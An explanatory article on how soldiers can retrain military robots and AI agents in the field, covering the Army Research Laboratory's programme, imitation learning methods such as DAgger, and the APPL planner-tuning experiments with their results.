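# Soldier-led adaptation of autonomous agents: how military operators can shape learning machines in the field

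## Why armies want machines that soldiers can adjust

Soldier-led adaptation means that the people who operate a military robot, drone or planning program change how it behaves, without waiting for the company that built it. A soldier might drive the machine for a few minutes so that its software can copy the driving, take the controls when it goes wrong, rate its behavior, tell it in words what to do instead, or give it pictures of something it hasn't seen before. The US Army Research Laboratory (ARL), which does the Army's fundamental research, calls this soldier-guided adaptation and was describing early versions of it by 2020. Armies want it because developers build a machine for the places and enemies they expect, and soldiers then use it somewhere else, against people trying to make it fail.

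### A robot that stalls in a narrow passage

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2020) showed the problem in a small experiment, reported in *APPLI*. They sent a Jackal, a small wheeled robot, through an obstacle course using conventional navigation software. Such software predicts where candidate pairs of forward and turning speeds would take the robot, then picks the pair that scores best for progress, closeness to the planned route and distance from obstacles. Its default settings limited the robot to half a metre per second and added a 30-centimetre margin around every obstacle. In the tight parts of the course the software found no acceptable motion, so the robot turned on the spot and backed up. In an open part the robot moved slowly. It averaged 134 seconds over five runs, with a standard deviation of 61, counting a 200-second penalty whenever it got stuck.

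The robot was in working order, but its default settings were a compromise for most kinds of place, and parts of the course did not suit them. Wang and colleagues had a computer work out better settings for individual places. For one tight spot, it cut the padding to 2 centimetres, roughly halved the top speed, and had the robot compare 13 forward speeds and 44 turning speeds instead of 6 and 20. For an open stretch, it raised the top speed to 1.9 metres per second. Any single list of settings would have worked badly in one of these places.

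The usual remedy is to bring in an expert who knows what each setting does and who finds better values by trial and error. Wang and colleagues point out that this can spoil the robot's driving in places where it used to do well. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *APPL*, a later paper from the same group, add that each round of tuning throws away the settings from the round before. Yet a person who knows nothing about the software can see that the robot is stuck, and can steer it through the gap. The group built its methods on that difference. (In the 2020 experiment the person who steered was one of the researchers, so it does not show how well a soldier would do the same job.)

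Suppose an infantry unit owns this robot and only the manufacturer may change its settings. A soldier reports that it stalls in corridors. The company has to find out what kind of corridor, reproduce the fault, choose new settings, check them and send an update. Until the update arrives, the unit either leaves the robot behind or steers it by hand, which ties up the soldier the autonomy was supposed to free.

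According to Air Force Times' *US special operations leaders frustrated by inability to modify their own equipment* (2026), Lt. Gen. Lawrence Ferguson, who commands the US Army's special operations forces, told a Senate subcommittee that the biggest challenge for most of his formations was that operators lack "the authority to tinker". He was referring mainly to drones, because each system's vendor holds the proprietary technology. In Defense One's *The right-to-repair fight could make or break US troops’ robot-war plans* (2026), Dara Massicot of the Carnegie Endowment attributes the problem to contracts that let manufacturers keep repair and data rights. Without those rights, the military has to wait for the contractor and pay its price, even for small fixes that troops could make themselves, according to *Who Controls the Wrench* from the think tank CSIS.

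Even with legal permission to change the Jackal's settings, a soldier would still have to know which ones to change and by how much. Methods of soldier-led adaptation are meant to solve this problem by letting the soldier show or tell the machine what good behaviour looks like, while software works out the settings.

Terrain and enemies make adjustable machines more necessary for armies than for most buyers of robots. Ethan Stump, an autonomy scientist at the Army Research Laboratory, says in the laboratory's *Army partnerships prepare academia for industry success in ground autonomy* (2026) that much commercial autonomy software assumes things that Army environments may lack, such as roads. In the Australian Army Journal article *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, West, Keene and colleagues describe an anti-drone jammer that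 stops protecting anyone once the enemy moves its drones to another frequency, because the operator cannot change the jammer's frequency band or power.

### Agents, policies and retraining

In AI, an agent is a machine or program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions. The Jackal and a program that proposes battle plans are both agents. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to turn what it observes into an action. For a robot with conventional navigation software, Xiao and colleagues write this rule as *a* = *G*(*x*; *θ*), where *x* is the robot's current state (its position, sensor readings and goal), *θ* is the list of planner parameters, such as top speed and obstacle padding, *G* is the navigation software, and *a* is the resulting action, a forward speed and a turning speed. If *θ* changes, the same robot in the same spot may act differently.

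In other agents, a neural network performs all of *G*. Its behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers called weights. Nobody can tell how a single weight affects the machine's driving, as they could with a setting like "top speed 0.5", so people change networks by training them.

Training is an automatic search for the numbers, whether weights or planner parameters, that make the agent do well by some measure. One measure is how closely the agent reproduces examples, such as a person's recorded driving or the labels on a set of pictures. Another is reward, a number the agent receives after each action. A designer might give a robot points for progress and take points away for collisions. The search then looks for the policy with the largest expected total reward, usually with later rewards shrunk a little: *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …, where *γ* is between 0 and 1. Good rewards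 are hard to write, which is one reason researchers ask people for demonstrations and ratings.

Retraining takes a model that already works and trains it further on new data. West and colleagues explain that military models often need this because learning from labelled examples assumes that the examples resemble the conditions in which the machine will work. In war that assumption rarely holds, because data are scarce or poor and the enemy may have tampered with what the sensors detect.

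These adjustments take time. In Xiao and colleagues' work, finding planner parameters from one human demonstration took about eight hours on a single laptop, even though the search covered only a handful of settings for a small robot. The group expected more computing power and better engineering to shorten the search considerably.

### The Army Research Laboratory's programme

The Army Research Laboratory (ARL) came to the subject through its Human Autonomy Teaming programme, which studies how soldiers and AI can work together. In ARL's *Researchers strive to make AI a Soldiers’ trusted ally* (2020), Amar Marathe, then the programme's manager, said that AI systems "tend to fall apart when you change the environment", while people cope with change much better. According to the same announcement, the team had devised ways for a person to teach a system new behaviour by giving it feedback,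 without a programmer having to rewrite it.

The book chapter *Human-Autonomy Teaming for the Tactical Edge* (Schaefer, Perelman and colleagues, 2021) named this work "soldier-guided AI adaptation" and made it one of four parts of a research plan. The other three are enabling soldiers to predict what AI will do, measuring how well soldiers understand it, and characterising how soldiers and AI perform together. Only soldier-guided adaptation changes the machine. The plan covers both robots and agents that exist only as software.

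Two years later, in an October briefing titled *Human Autonomy Teaming & the Information for Mixed Squads Laboratory*, Lane and Rexwinkle (2023) defined soldier-guided adaptation as machine learning methods that let soldiers rapidly train and adapt autonomous systems in the field, so that the systems work in a team with them under new or changing conditions. Corde Lane directed ARL's human research, and Joe Rexwinkle led the adaptation thrust. By then, the other thrusts had changed to cover dividing tasks among soldiers and machines, assessing the team, and carrying lessons from one mission to the next.

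The briefing's argument starts from the OODA loop, US Air Force colonel John Boyd's model of combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Much discussion of military AI is about running this cycle faster than the enemy. Lane and Rexwinkle argue that the enemy will attack the cycle itself. At best, such an attack stops a force from making decisions, and at worst it causes the force to make bad ones. An army therefore needs to be able to repair its cycle quickly as well as run it fast, and a machine that only its developer can change is slow to repair.

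The briefing lists five requirements for these methods. They should need less data and less labelling, the slow work of marking by hand what each picture or recording contains. Retraining should be much faster and should not require experts. The methods should also apply to different forms of autonomy and AI, including mobility, target acquisition and decision support.

The slides don't quantify these requirements, so they give no way to tell when a method has met them. The requirements also conflict. The Jackal methods need only one demonstration, or four short takeovers, because they only have to find a few planner parameters. For the same reason, they can't help with a drone whose neural network mistakes a decoy for a tank.

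In the Army Research Laboratory (ARL) announcement *Army advances research in robotics, AI and autonomy* (2025), Brandon Perelman, by then the programme's manager, described software tools for planning, carrying out and reviewing missions. The tools line up a robot's video, position and timing data so that soldiers can work out when it deviated and why. Soldiers can then correct its behaviour with human-guided machine learning, ARL's broader term for having people teach machines. The announcement reports no trial and does not give the number of soldiers who corrected a robot or the time they needed. An undated programme page, *Human Autonomy Teaming (HAT)*, presents as an open question how to let soldiers retrain autonomy "at the edge", meaning out with the unit.

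The thrust is harder to trace in 2026. Marathe now manages COA-GPT, an experimental program that uses generative AI to draft military plans. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), ARL took the program to a large Army exercise in July, and soldiers' feedback goes to the team that refines it. ExecutiveGov's *Army Research Lab Demos AI & Soldier-Autonomous Teaming* reports that on 27 August the laboratory showed visitors air and ground robots that soldiers direct in ordinary language. Neither account mentions soldier-guided adaptation. Defense Daily's *LaNeve Redesignates Army’s FCC To Be New Futures and Autonomous Systems Command* reports that the new command will take over the work of ARL's parent, DEVCOM. It is unclear whether the thrust continues under its old name or has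 been absorbed into other projects.

ARL still studies adaptation in a looser sense. In a study dated 30 September 2026, 13 soldiers spent two weeks in a simulation running a mixed formation: a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, an aircraft and small drones, against an enemy force under human control. The formation adapted rapidly and found effective ways to coordinate, according to Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026). Judging by that account, the soldiers learned to work with the machines without anyone retraining them. The article also lists problems the Army has yet to solve, including what happens when a machine meets circumstances its programming does not anticipate. The matter is somewhat urgent because a 1 October memo directs the Army to prioritize fielding autonomous artillery, combat vehicles, mine-clearing systems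 and more by fiscal 2028, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026).

### Between engagements, not during them

In the Australian Army Journal, West and colleagues define adaptation more exactly. They define tactical adaptability as a unit's ability to change its tactics, techniques or procedures quickly as battlefield conditions change. They also call a robotic or AI system tactically adaptable if people can modify it between engagements, either to suit a changed environment or to exploit or counter a sudden advance in technology. "Environment" here includes the enemy's conduct, the ground, and the state of one's own side.

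West and colleagues distinguish adaptability from flexibility, robustness and resilience. Flexibility is the ability to fill several predefined roles, as a multi-role aircraft does. Robustness is the ability to keep working under stress, like an armoured vehicle that survives repeated hits. Resilience is the ability to recover after damage, but they note that a force that only recovers may repeat its failure. Adaptability requires a change made in response to something people have observed. Their example is a drone whose image recognition model gets an update overnight so that it can identify a new enemy uniform by morning.

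The line between flexibility and adaptability is less sharp than it looks, but the Jackal robot illustrates the difference. After training, the robot is flexible because it can switch between learned lists of settings as it drives, moving slowly and close to the walls in one place and fast in another. It adapts when a person takes over in a new kind of passage and the software learns a new list from the takeover. Unlike switching between existing lists, this learning needs time for computation.

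West and colleagues' main practical judgment is that adaptation during contact with the enemy may be an ambition but is unrealistic with current technology, and that the hours or days between engagements are the practical time for it. They offer no experiment to support this, but it fits other evidence. The eight hours on a laptop would fit into a night but not into a firefight. Lane and Rexwinkle, planners at ARL, had also placed faster retraining in the period of consolidation before the next mission. The judgment covers changes to models, payloads and control settings. A spoken order to a robot can take effect in seconds, but it may change only the task and leave the policy that carries it out as it was.

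Armies already encourage soldiers to adapt quickly. Under Australian and allied doctrine, commanders state their intent and let junior leaders decide how to achieve it. However, as West and colleagues put it, "soldiers are empowered to be adaptive, but not to adapt their equipment".

### Approving an action and changing the machine

Soldier-led adaptation and human control over weapons serve different purposes, but they are easy to confuse because both put a person "in the loop".

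In an approval loop, the machine proposes an action and a person allows or forbids it. An Army experiment at Fort Bragg in 2026 included an anti-drone turret whose weapon needed a human's authorisation, according to Military Times. If the operator of such a turret refused ten times because it kept picking out birds, the refusals would protect those birds, but the turret would still pick out the eleventh. In an adaptation loop, someone would use the ten refusals as training data to change the model.

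The power to approve or veto a machine's actions is separate from the power to change how it behaves, and soldiers may have one without the other. A weapon may require approval for every shot but run software that nobody in the unit can change. A supply robot may drive all day without needing approval, using a policy that its crew retrained the night before.

Both loops operated in July 2026 during Project Convergence Capstone 6, an exercise at Fort Irwin in the Mojave Desert. Soldiers there flew the Bolt-M, an attack drone made by Anduril, according to DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026). The soldiers ran the approval loop, in which the military required a person to take an active part in each of the drone's AI-enabled decisions.

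Vendors adapted the systems away from the training area. The drone overheated if it stayed in the air too long. Anduril gave the soldiers a cheat sheet for dealing with this, and elsewhere in the exercise other troops laid ice-soaked T-shirts over hot hardware. Evaluators noted soldiers' complaints, matched them with the systems' logs where they could, and passed the results to developers and senior leaders. Anduril said it was speeding up changes to its procedures, software and heat management. The Army's test command reports that vendors do fix software problems between exercises, so this process works, but only as fast as the vendor and the exercise schedule allow. Some information is also lost along the way. The Army kept vendors out of the training area so that soldiers would fight without contractor support, and a spokesperson for Teledyne, another drone maker, complained that this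 made it hard to tell a malfunction from an operator's mistake.

### Who makes the change, and how long it takes

It is more useful to distinguish methods of adaptation by who makes the change than by their technical names. The soldier may make it directly, when the machine learns from the soldier's driving or ratings. A specialist may make it using data that soldiers collected, or a developer may make it in response to soldiers' reports, as at Fort Irwin. A manufacturer may call its product "soldier-driven" in all three cases, though the soldier's power over the machine is very different in each.

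How long the change takes depends on which steps are counted. The eight hours on Xiao and colleagues' laptop cover only the computation. Someone had to drive the robot beforehand, and in an army someone would have to check the new settings afterwards and load them. A fair measure runs from when a soldier notices the problem to when the unit's machine behaves differently. West and colleagues want an army to be able to produce, check and install an update within 24 to 72 hours.

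West and colleagues describe two cases of rapid adaptation. During a NATO exercise in electronic warfare, jamming cut the radio links to a unit's robotic vehicles, and technicians fitted other communication modules overnight, in time for the next day's mission. The change was quick because the vehicles had interchangeable parts, and it required no retraining. In Ukraine in mid-2022, Russian troops used new camouflage and decoys that confused the object recognition on small drones. Ukrainian soldiers supplied new pictures that let volunteer engineers retrain the model remotely, and a software patch reached the drones within days. West and colleagues also treat the Ukrainian case as a warning, because units that make private arrangements with volunteers can end up with different software on drones that have to work together, and with changes that nobody has properly checked.

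## Teaching a machine by driving it and taking over

People who know nothing about a robot's software can usually drive it with a game controller. The simplest way to use that skill is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy a person's actions, so nobody has to write a reward function. While the person drives, the robot records its sensor readings and the person's control inputs at each moment. Training then searches for the policy *π* that minimises the sum of ‖*π*(*s*) − *a*‖² over the recording, where *s* is a situation the person met and *a* is what the person did in it.

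### Why small copying errors add up

Even if the copy is good, the robot may drift slightly left as it drives down a track. If the person never drove there, the recording contains no example of steering back. The policy's next action is then partly a guess, and a bad guess takes the robot further from anything in the recording.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show how bad this can get. Let *ε* be the chance that the policy errs in a situation like those the person met, and let *T* be the number of steps in the task. If mistakes had no after-effects, the policy would make about *Tε* of them. But one mistake can leave the machine in unfamiliar situations for the rest of the task. A mistake at any of the *T* steps can therefore lead to up to *T* mistakes, so the total can reach *T*²*ε*. With 500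 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the policy would average half a mistake per run without after-effects, but up to 250 with them. This is a worst case, but some tasks reach it.

The calculation treats each action as right or wrong, which suits a choice between a few buttons. Steering and throttle vary continuously, so a copy is always slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a stable machine, where small disturbances die away. The proof uses two machines that respond differently to the controls, each with an expert driver whose habits suit only that machine. The recordings are not enough to identify which machine the learner has been given, and any simple policy that copies the recorded driving well will make one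 of the two unstable. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands eventually worked better than every policy the researchers had trained.

The proof covers smooth policies that pick one action at a time from the current situation. In the same simulation, policies that committed to four or eight actions at once did better. Plain cloning also keeps its errors small if the expert's recorded driving is spread widely enough around the usual path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies, on the grounds that a different learning procedure alone can't prevent the exponential growth. This suggests that a single clean run is poor teaching material, and that a soldier making a recording could help by drifting off the path and steering back.

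However, Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the machine is unstable, no method can avoid the problem by learning only from recordings of the expert. Once the learner starts to act, it needs more contact with the expert or the world.

### Collecting examples where the machine goes wrong

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner first copies the expert and then drives by itself. The expert says what the right action would have been in each situation the learner reached. The learner retrains on all the data so far, including these answers, and the cycle repeats. After a few rounds, the data include the kinds of trouble this learner gets into.

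The learner's total penalty then exceeds the expert's by roughly *uTε*, where *ε* is now the error rate in situations the learner itself reaches, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the penalty if the expert drives from then on. If an expert could recover from any mistake within a few steps, *u* is small and the extra penalty grows only in proportion to the length of the task. If one wrong turn sends the vehicle into a ravine, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the guarantee is no better than before. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, adds that the guarantee rests on assumptions about how well the learner can do in the situations it visits, and does not cover learning from a limited amount of data.

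With DAgger, human teachers must say what they would do while the machine does something else. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that this is less safe and probably produces worse answers, because people steer oddly when the vehicle doesn't respond to them. In their version, the expert watches and takes full control when the policy struggles, and the software adds the correction to the training data. HG-DAgger did better than both DAgger and behaviour cloning on simulated and real driving tasks. It also learned how uncertain the policy could be before its driving became unsafe.

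A machine can use such an uncertainty estimate to determine when to hand over control. *TubeDAgger* (2025) describes a rule with two thresholds. Control passes to the expert when the policy's predicted uncertainty rises above the upper threshold, and returns only when it falls below the lower one. With a single threshold, control might switch back and forth several times in one bend. But these schemes depend on accurate uncertainty estimates, as *Physical AI* notes, and a policy that is wrong but has low predicted uncertainty would not hand over control. If the person decides when to step in instead, they have to keep watching, which is a considerable workload.

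By 2026, takeovers had become an established part of robot learning. *Physical AI* cites BC-Z, a system that collected them across many tasks to teach robots to recover from errors. According to the survey, developers can select and weight the records afterwards, regardless of who asked for the takeover. In an army, a specialist could throw out a tired operator's bad corrections before retraining.

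### Landing a drone after a few minutes of flying

ARL took up the idea in *Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction* (2018). Waytowich, Goecks and Lawhern proposed a teaching order based on how people teach one another: demonstrate the task, step in while the pupil is learning, and criticise once the pupil is fairly good. They wanted people to be able to train a machine on the spot without expert programming.

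*Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues, 2018) tested the first two stages. Four participants each taught a simulated quadrotor to land on a small pad on top of a vehicle. The drone started at a random spot above the pad, and a landing within half a metre of the centre counted as a success. The policy was a small neural network that received 15 numbers, including the drone's speed and the pad's position in the camera image. A separate, hand-coded vision program found the pad, so the network only had to learn to fly.

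In the combined condition, a participant flew the first half of the training episodes from start to finish. The network then took over, and the participant held down a joystick trigger whenever the network needed correcting. Goecks and colleagues wanted corrections to take effect at once, so their software kept retraining the network in the background during the session. In an earlier drone project that used DAgger, people had instead supplied their answers after each flight, from slowed-down video. The same participants also trained networks with demonstrations alone and with interventions alone, over the same number of episodes.

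After 20 episodes, the combined method produced networks that landed successfully in 90.25% of test runs on average, compared with 76.25% for demonstrations alone. After eight episodes, the success rates were 74.75% and 54%. Interventions alone did worst, because the network began by acting randomly and took a long time to become stable.

The 20-episode version needed about 1,575 recorded samples, 38% fewer than demonstrations alone. At the drone's rate of 10.5 actions a second, those samples amount to two and a half minutes of human flying. The average reduction across all the amounts of training the team tried was 32%.

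For comparison, the team gave the task to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error. When it was rewarded only for landing, it still failed after 1,000 episodes. It mastered the task when the researchers fixed the throttle and heading so that the drone sank at a steady speed, but by fixing these controls they had already solved the hard part themselves.

The averages are rough because the experiment had four participants. After eight episodes, each average had a standard error of about nine percentage points. The experiment took place entirely in a simulator. Goecks and colleagues expected the method to transfer to real drones, but said that running the learning software on a small drone's computer was a critical hurdle.

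In an undated interview with Osborn for the defence outlet Warrior Maven, Nicholas Waytowich of ARL showed a video of a drone landing on a tank while a person corrected it. He described current AI as brittle and usually dependent on a team of engineers behind the scenes, and said the aim was for soldiers to adapt it in the field. The simulated experiment came close to that, because participants changed the policy themselves within a session, but engineers had already chosen the sensors, the network and the vision program. Goecks and colleagues also observe that learning from interventions moves the job of providing a fail-safe from the developer to the user. In an army, the soldier at the controls would then be responsible for preventing a crash.

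### Learning which ground a driver prefers

A cloned policy copies the driver's control inputs, but the reasons behind them are often more useful to learn. For example, someone who drives the long way round a meadow has shown a preference for road over grass, which would hold in other places too.

Wigness, Rogers and Navarro-Serment (2022), in *Robot navigation from human demonstration*, recover such preferences with inverse optimal control, which infers from a path the reward the driver seemed to be pursuing. A vision program labels the parts of each camera image as road, grass and so on, while a laser scanner finds obstacles. The robot adds this information to a grid map of the ground, with one layer for each feature. Blurred copies of the layers record how near each square is to a feature, so the robot can learn to follow the edge of a road as well as stay on it.

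Each square *s* then gets a reward *R*(*s*) = *w* · *φ*(*s*), where *φ*(*s*) lists the features of the square and *w* holds a weight for each feature. The method assumes that a path becomes exponentially more likely as its total reward rises:

*P*(path) ∝ exp(*w* · *φ*(path)),

where *φ*(path) adds up the features of all the squares on it. Training compares the features on the driver's path with those on the paths the current weights would favour. Suppose the driver crossed two squares of grass where the current weights would lead the robot across twenty. The weight for grass goes down, and the comparison starts again, until the two totals match. The robot can then plan routes over ground where nobody has driven it.

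Many rewards could explain the same drive. This method chooses the one that adds no preferences beyond those needed to match the driver, which is why it can work from few examples. However, the reward is a simple weighted sum, so it couldn't express a preference for grass only where it runs beside a wall unless someone added a layer for exactly that. Wigness and colleagues rejected more flexible methods because they need more demonstrations.

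They tested the robot outdoors and report that a few drives were enough to teach it several behaviours reliably. The earlier conference version, Wigness, Rogers and Navarro-Serment (2018), had already demonstrated teaching an additional behaviour in the field. In the later work, a person can take over during live operation when the robot's behaviour deteriorates or the surroundings change. The system also accepts layers unrelated to terrain, such as areas that people already believe to be dangerous. A unit could presumably use such a layer to mark a street the enemy can see.

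All of this depends on correct terrain labels. If the vision program labels mud as road, a robot that has learned to give roads a high weight will drive toward the mud. A soldier who keeps steering it away will lower that weight for real roads too. The right fix is to retrain the vision program.

### Leaving the planner in place and learning its settings

Adaptive Planner Parameter Learning (APPL), which the University of Texas at Austin developed with ARL, changes less of the machine than behaviour cloning with a neural network does. In the formula *a* = *G*(*x*; *θ*), behaviour cloning would replace the planner *G*, while APPL keeps *G* and searches only for better parameters *θ*. The search does not require knowing what any parameter does.

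Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2020) began with demonstrations in *APPLD*. One of the researchers, who played video games but didn't know the planner's inner workings, drove a Jackal robot through a maze once, in 52 seconds. The maze had a stretch with curved walls, a field of obstacles, a narrow corridor and an open space. The software then went through four steps.

1. It split the recording into contexts, or stretches in which the surroundings and the driving stay much the same. An algorithm looked for moments when the laser readings and the driver's commands changed character, and it found four contexts, one for each part of the maze.
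2. It fitted *θ* for each context by minimising the sum of ‖*a* − *G*(*x*; *θ*)‖ over the recorded moments. The planner received the recorded sensor data with trial settings, the software compared its commands with the driver's, and a search routine proposed new settings. This is behaviour cloning again, but with eight adjustable numbers in place of thousands.
3. It trained a small neural network, the context predictor, to tell from the sensor data which context the robot was in.
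4. On the move, the robot took the predictor's most frequent answer over a short period, so that one odd reading would not switch the settings, and loaded the matching *θ*.

The complete rule is *a* = *G*(*x*; *M*(*B*(*x*))), where *B* predicts the context and *M* looks up its settings. In the corridor, the fitted settings cut the top speed to 0.25 metres per second and raised the number of turning speeds the planner compared from 20 to 59. Driving slowly gave the onboard computer time for the extra comparisons. In the open, the top speed rose to 1.59 metres per second.

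The robot completed every trial and averaged 43 seconds, nine seconds faster than the person it had copied. With default settings, it failed in eight of ten trials in the corridor. Xiao and colleagues also fitted a single list of settings to the whole drive, which worked worse than the default settings. The robot then failed in nine of ten trials along the curved walls and in all ten trials in both the obstacle field and the corridor. So the method depends on splitting the drive into contexts.

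The software outperformed the driver it imitated. The driver sometimes overshot or stopped and started, but the software could imitate the driver only through the planner, which moves smoothly when its settings are suitable.

A second experiment used a larger robot with a different planner in a university hallway. The demonstration took 17 seconds, and the software found only one context and fitted five settings in about two hours. A group of roboticists had previously spent several days tuning that robot by trial and error. The fitted settings reproduced the demonstration more closely than the roboticists' settings did, with an error of 0.067 against 0.094. But the software had minimised that same error on the same recording, so the comparison is little evidence of who tuned the robot better, and the time saved is the stronger finding. The researchers thought the robot also drove better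 in the hallway, though they didn't measure it.

Browne (2020) reported in *Soldiers Learning How to Train Robots* that ARL was demonstrating the method on several experimental Army vehicles. Garrett Warnell, one of the method's inventors, said that soldiers would be able to improve autonomous systems "simply by operating their vehicles as normal". The group's next experiment gives some reason to doubt that ordinary driving provides the best training data.

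### Four takeovers against a full demonstration

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, one of the researchers followed the Jackal through the obstacle course and took over only where it needed help, which happened four times. Two takeovers corrected the failures in tight spots. The other two corrected poor driving, once when the robot was crawling through an open area and once when it was entering a narrow corridor jerkily. Each time, the researcher stopped the robot, drove it back to where the trouble had begun, and showed it a better way through.

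Each takeover formed its own context, so the software didn't need to split the recording. It fitted a *θ* to each context as before. But four short corrections don't cover a whole course, so the robot needed a way to detect when none of them applied. The context predictor gave a confidence between 0 and 1 with each prediction. At 0.8 or above, the robot used the learned settings, and below that it returned to the defaults. In an unfamiliar place, the robot should do no worse than it did before anyone taught it, provided the confidence scores are reliable.

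The researchers ran five trials in each condition, on the same course and on a new one. For the full demonstration, they added recordings of a person driving through the places where the default settings already worked well. The table gives average times and standard deviations, with a 200-second penalty for getting stuck.

| What the robot learned from | Original course | New course |
|---|---|---|
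| Nothing (default settings) | 134.0 ± 60.6 s | 109.2 ± 50.8 s |
| Two takeovers correcting failures | 77.4 ± 2.8 s | 71.0 ± 0.7 s |
| All four takeovers | 70.6 ± 3.2 s | 59.0 ± 0.7 s |
| Full demonstration | 78.0 ± 2.7 s | 62.0 ± 2.0 s |

Correcting the failures produced most of the improvement and made the robot far more consistent. Correcting the slow and jerky driving saved another 7 seconds on the original course and 12 on the new one. The new course was a fairly easy test because, as Xiao and colleagues explain in their overview of the APPL methods, it had similar kinds of places in a different order.

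The full demonstration contained everything in the four takeovers, yet it produced a slower robot. Wang and colleagues suspect the extra driving was the cause, because the person drove more cautiously than the planner in places where the robot already did well, and the software copied that caution. The fitted settings support this explanation, since the two lists learned from the extra driving limited the robot to 0.37 and 0.31 metres per second, while the default allowed 0.5. People are likely to improve on the robot if they take over only when it is doing badly, but if they drive everywhere they will sometimes replace good driving with worse.

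Wang and colleagues then tried the settings on 300 simulated courses without any new teaching, running each version 12 times on each course. The next table shows the share of courses on which each version was significantly faster or slower than the default settings.

| What the robot learned from | Confidence threshold | Faster than default | Slower than default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two takeovers correcting failures | no | 10% | 50% |
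| Two takeovers correcting failures | yes | 6% | 4% |
| All four takeovers | no | 47% | 5% |
| All four takeovers | yes | 44% | 3% |
| Full demonstration | no | 40% | 7% |
| Full demonstration | yes | 33% | 7% |

At the significance level they used, chance alone would put two or three per cent of the courses in each column, so the smallest figures mean little. (These numbers come from the published tables. The text of the later overview disagrees with them in places, and two of its average time savings seem to have been swapped.)

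Correcting only the robot's failures nearly halved its time on the real course but barely helped in simulation. The real course had two tight spots where the default settings failed. Many of the simulated courses were fairly open at the beginning and end, so a robot gained more from having learned to speed up. A soldier who steps in only when the robot is stuck would never teach it to go faster in open areas.

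The threshold mattered a lot when the robot had learned only from failures. Without it, the robot had to drive everywhere with settings meant for tight spots, and it was slower than the default on half the courses. With all four takeovers, the threshold made little difference because the learned settings already covered most kinds of place. It is therefore likely to be most useful in the first day or two, when a unit has made only a few corrections.

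### Rating the robot's driving

*APPLE* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes a variant for people who can't take the controls of a moving robot or would rather not risk a collision. The person only watches and gives evaluative feedback. The software learns a function *F*(*x*, *θ*) that predicts the rating a person would give if the robot used settings *θ* in state *x*, and the robot picks the settings with the highest predicted rating. The takeover method instead picks settings based on how closely the surroundings resemble a place where someone once intervened.

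In the physical test, a researcher followed the Jackal for about half an hour and pressed a button whenever its driving seemed bad. The software took a rating twice a second and counted no press as approval, which saved the researcher effort but would also reward bad driving whenever they looked away. The robot chose among the default list of settings and four others that the team had learned from takeovers on that course.

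The ratings brought the average time down to 75.2 seconds, compared with 79.8 for choosing by resemblance and 143.1 for the default. On a new course the times were 83.9, 86.4 and 150.5 seconds. The small advantage over the takeover method was not statistically significant. Ratings also need something good to choose from. Wang and colleagues found that without a reasonable set of candidates the method usually failed to learn, so someone has to drive or tune the robot first. Its attraction is speed, because the robot learns during the session and nobody has to wait for a long fitting run. (Live ratings can also train a whole policy, without a planner underneath, but that is a harder problem.)

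### Computer training with local repairs

The APPL group also built a version that needs no person. According to Xiao and colleagues' overview, it was trained by reinforcement learning to choose planner settings on 250 simulated courses, using 500 processors for about six hours. On a real course, the resulting robot took 34.4 seconds on average, compared with 43.2 using settings learned from a human demonstration on that same course and 72.8 using the defaults, not counting an additional default run that failed. The demonstrator had driven conservatively in places, and a robot fitted to that driving is limited in the same way.

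A further experiment gives part of the reason for soldiers to teach the robot even when a laboratory can train it this well with a computer cluster. The group tested the simulator-trained robot on four real courses and let people help when it drove poorly. On the first course, which was open, it needed no help and took 4.4 seconds, compared with 9.8 for the default. On the second, one demonstration cut its time from 18.6 seconds to 12.5.

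On the third course, which had a very narrow corridor, the simulator training did not help. The time was 57.5 seconds with it and 56.9 with the default. Settings from the demonstration on the previous course cut the time to 38.1 seconds. A takeover in the corridor then brought it to 37.0, a difference too small to count as an improvement. On the fourth course, ratings reduced the time from 88.8 seconds to 76.4.

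The group then put the robot back into the simulator and used the human-taught versions to guide its practice. The retrained robot took 81.6 seconds on the fourth course, down from 103.4 after the first round of simulator training. It was slower than the version people had tuned for that course, but it also had to handle hundreds of others. This suggests a division of labour in which a central laboratory trains the robot broadly, soldiers correct its behaviour for the place they are in, and the laboratory works their corrections into the next release. The soldiers' changes would take hours, and the wait for the laboratory's would depend on its release schedule.

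### Whether a unit could do this overnight

In every APPL test whose human teacher is identified, a member of the research team drove, corrected or rated the robot. Some of these people didn't know the planner well, but they knew what the experiment was for and how to make a clean recording. Tired soldiers with other things to watch might step in late or fail to notice that the robot is driving too slowly. Wang and colleagues call for a study with users of different skill levels.

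The Jackal is also a small robot, and it drove through artificial obstacle courses. Its laser scanner measured in three dimensions, but the software flattened the readings into a single plane for navigation. A flat scan can't distinguish tall grass from a wall, and adjusting the speed or padding can't supply the missing information. Warnell's stated goal in 2020 was off-road driving by combat vehicles. That would require something like Wigness's terrain preferences as well as good planner settings, and a mistake at a combat vehicle's weight and speed would do much more damage.

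Keeping the planner preserves its collision checks, which is an advantage over a neural network that drives by itself. But APPL can change the planner's safety margin. One of the failure corrections cut it to 2 centimetres, which leaves little room for sensor error. An army would probably want to fix a minimum margin before letting the software search for settings.

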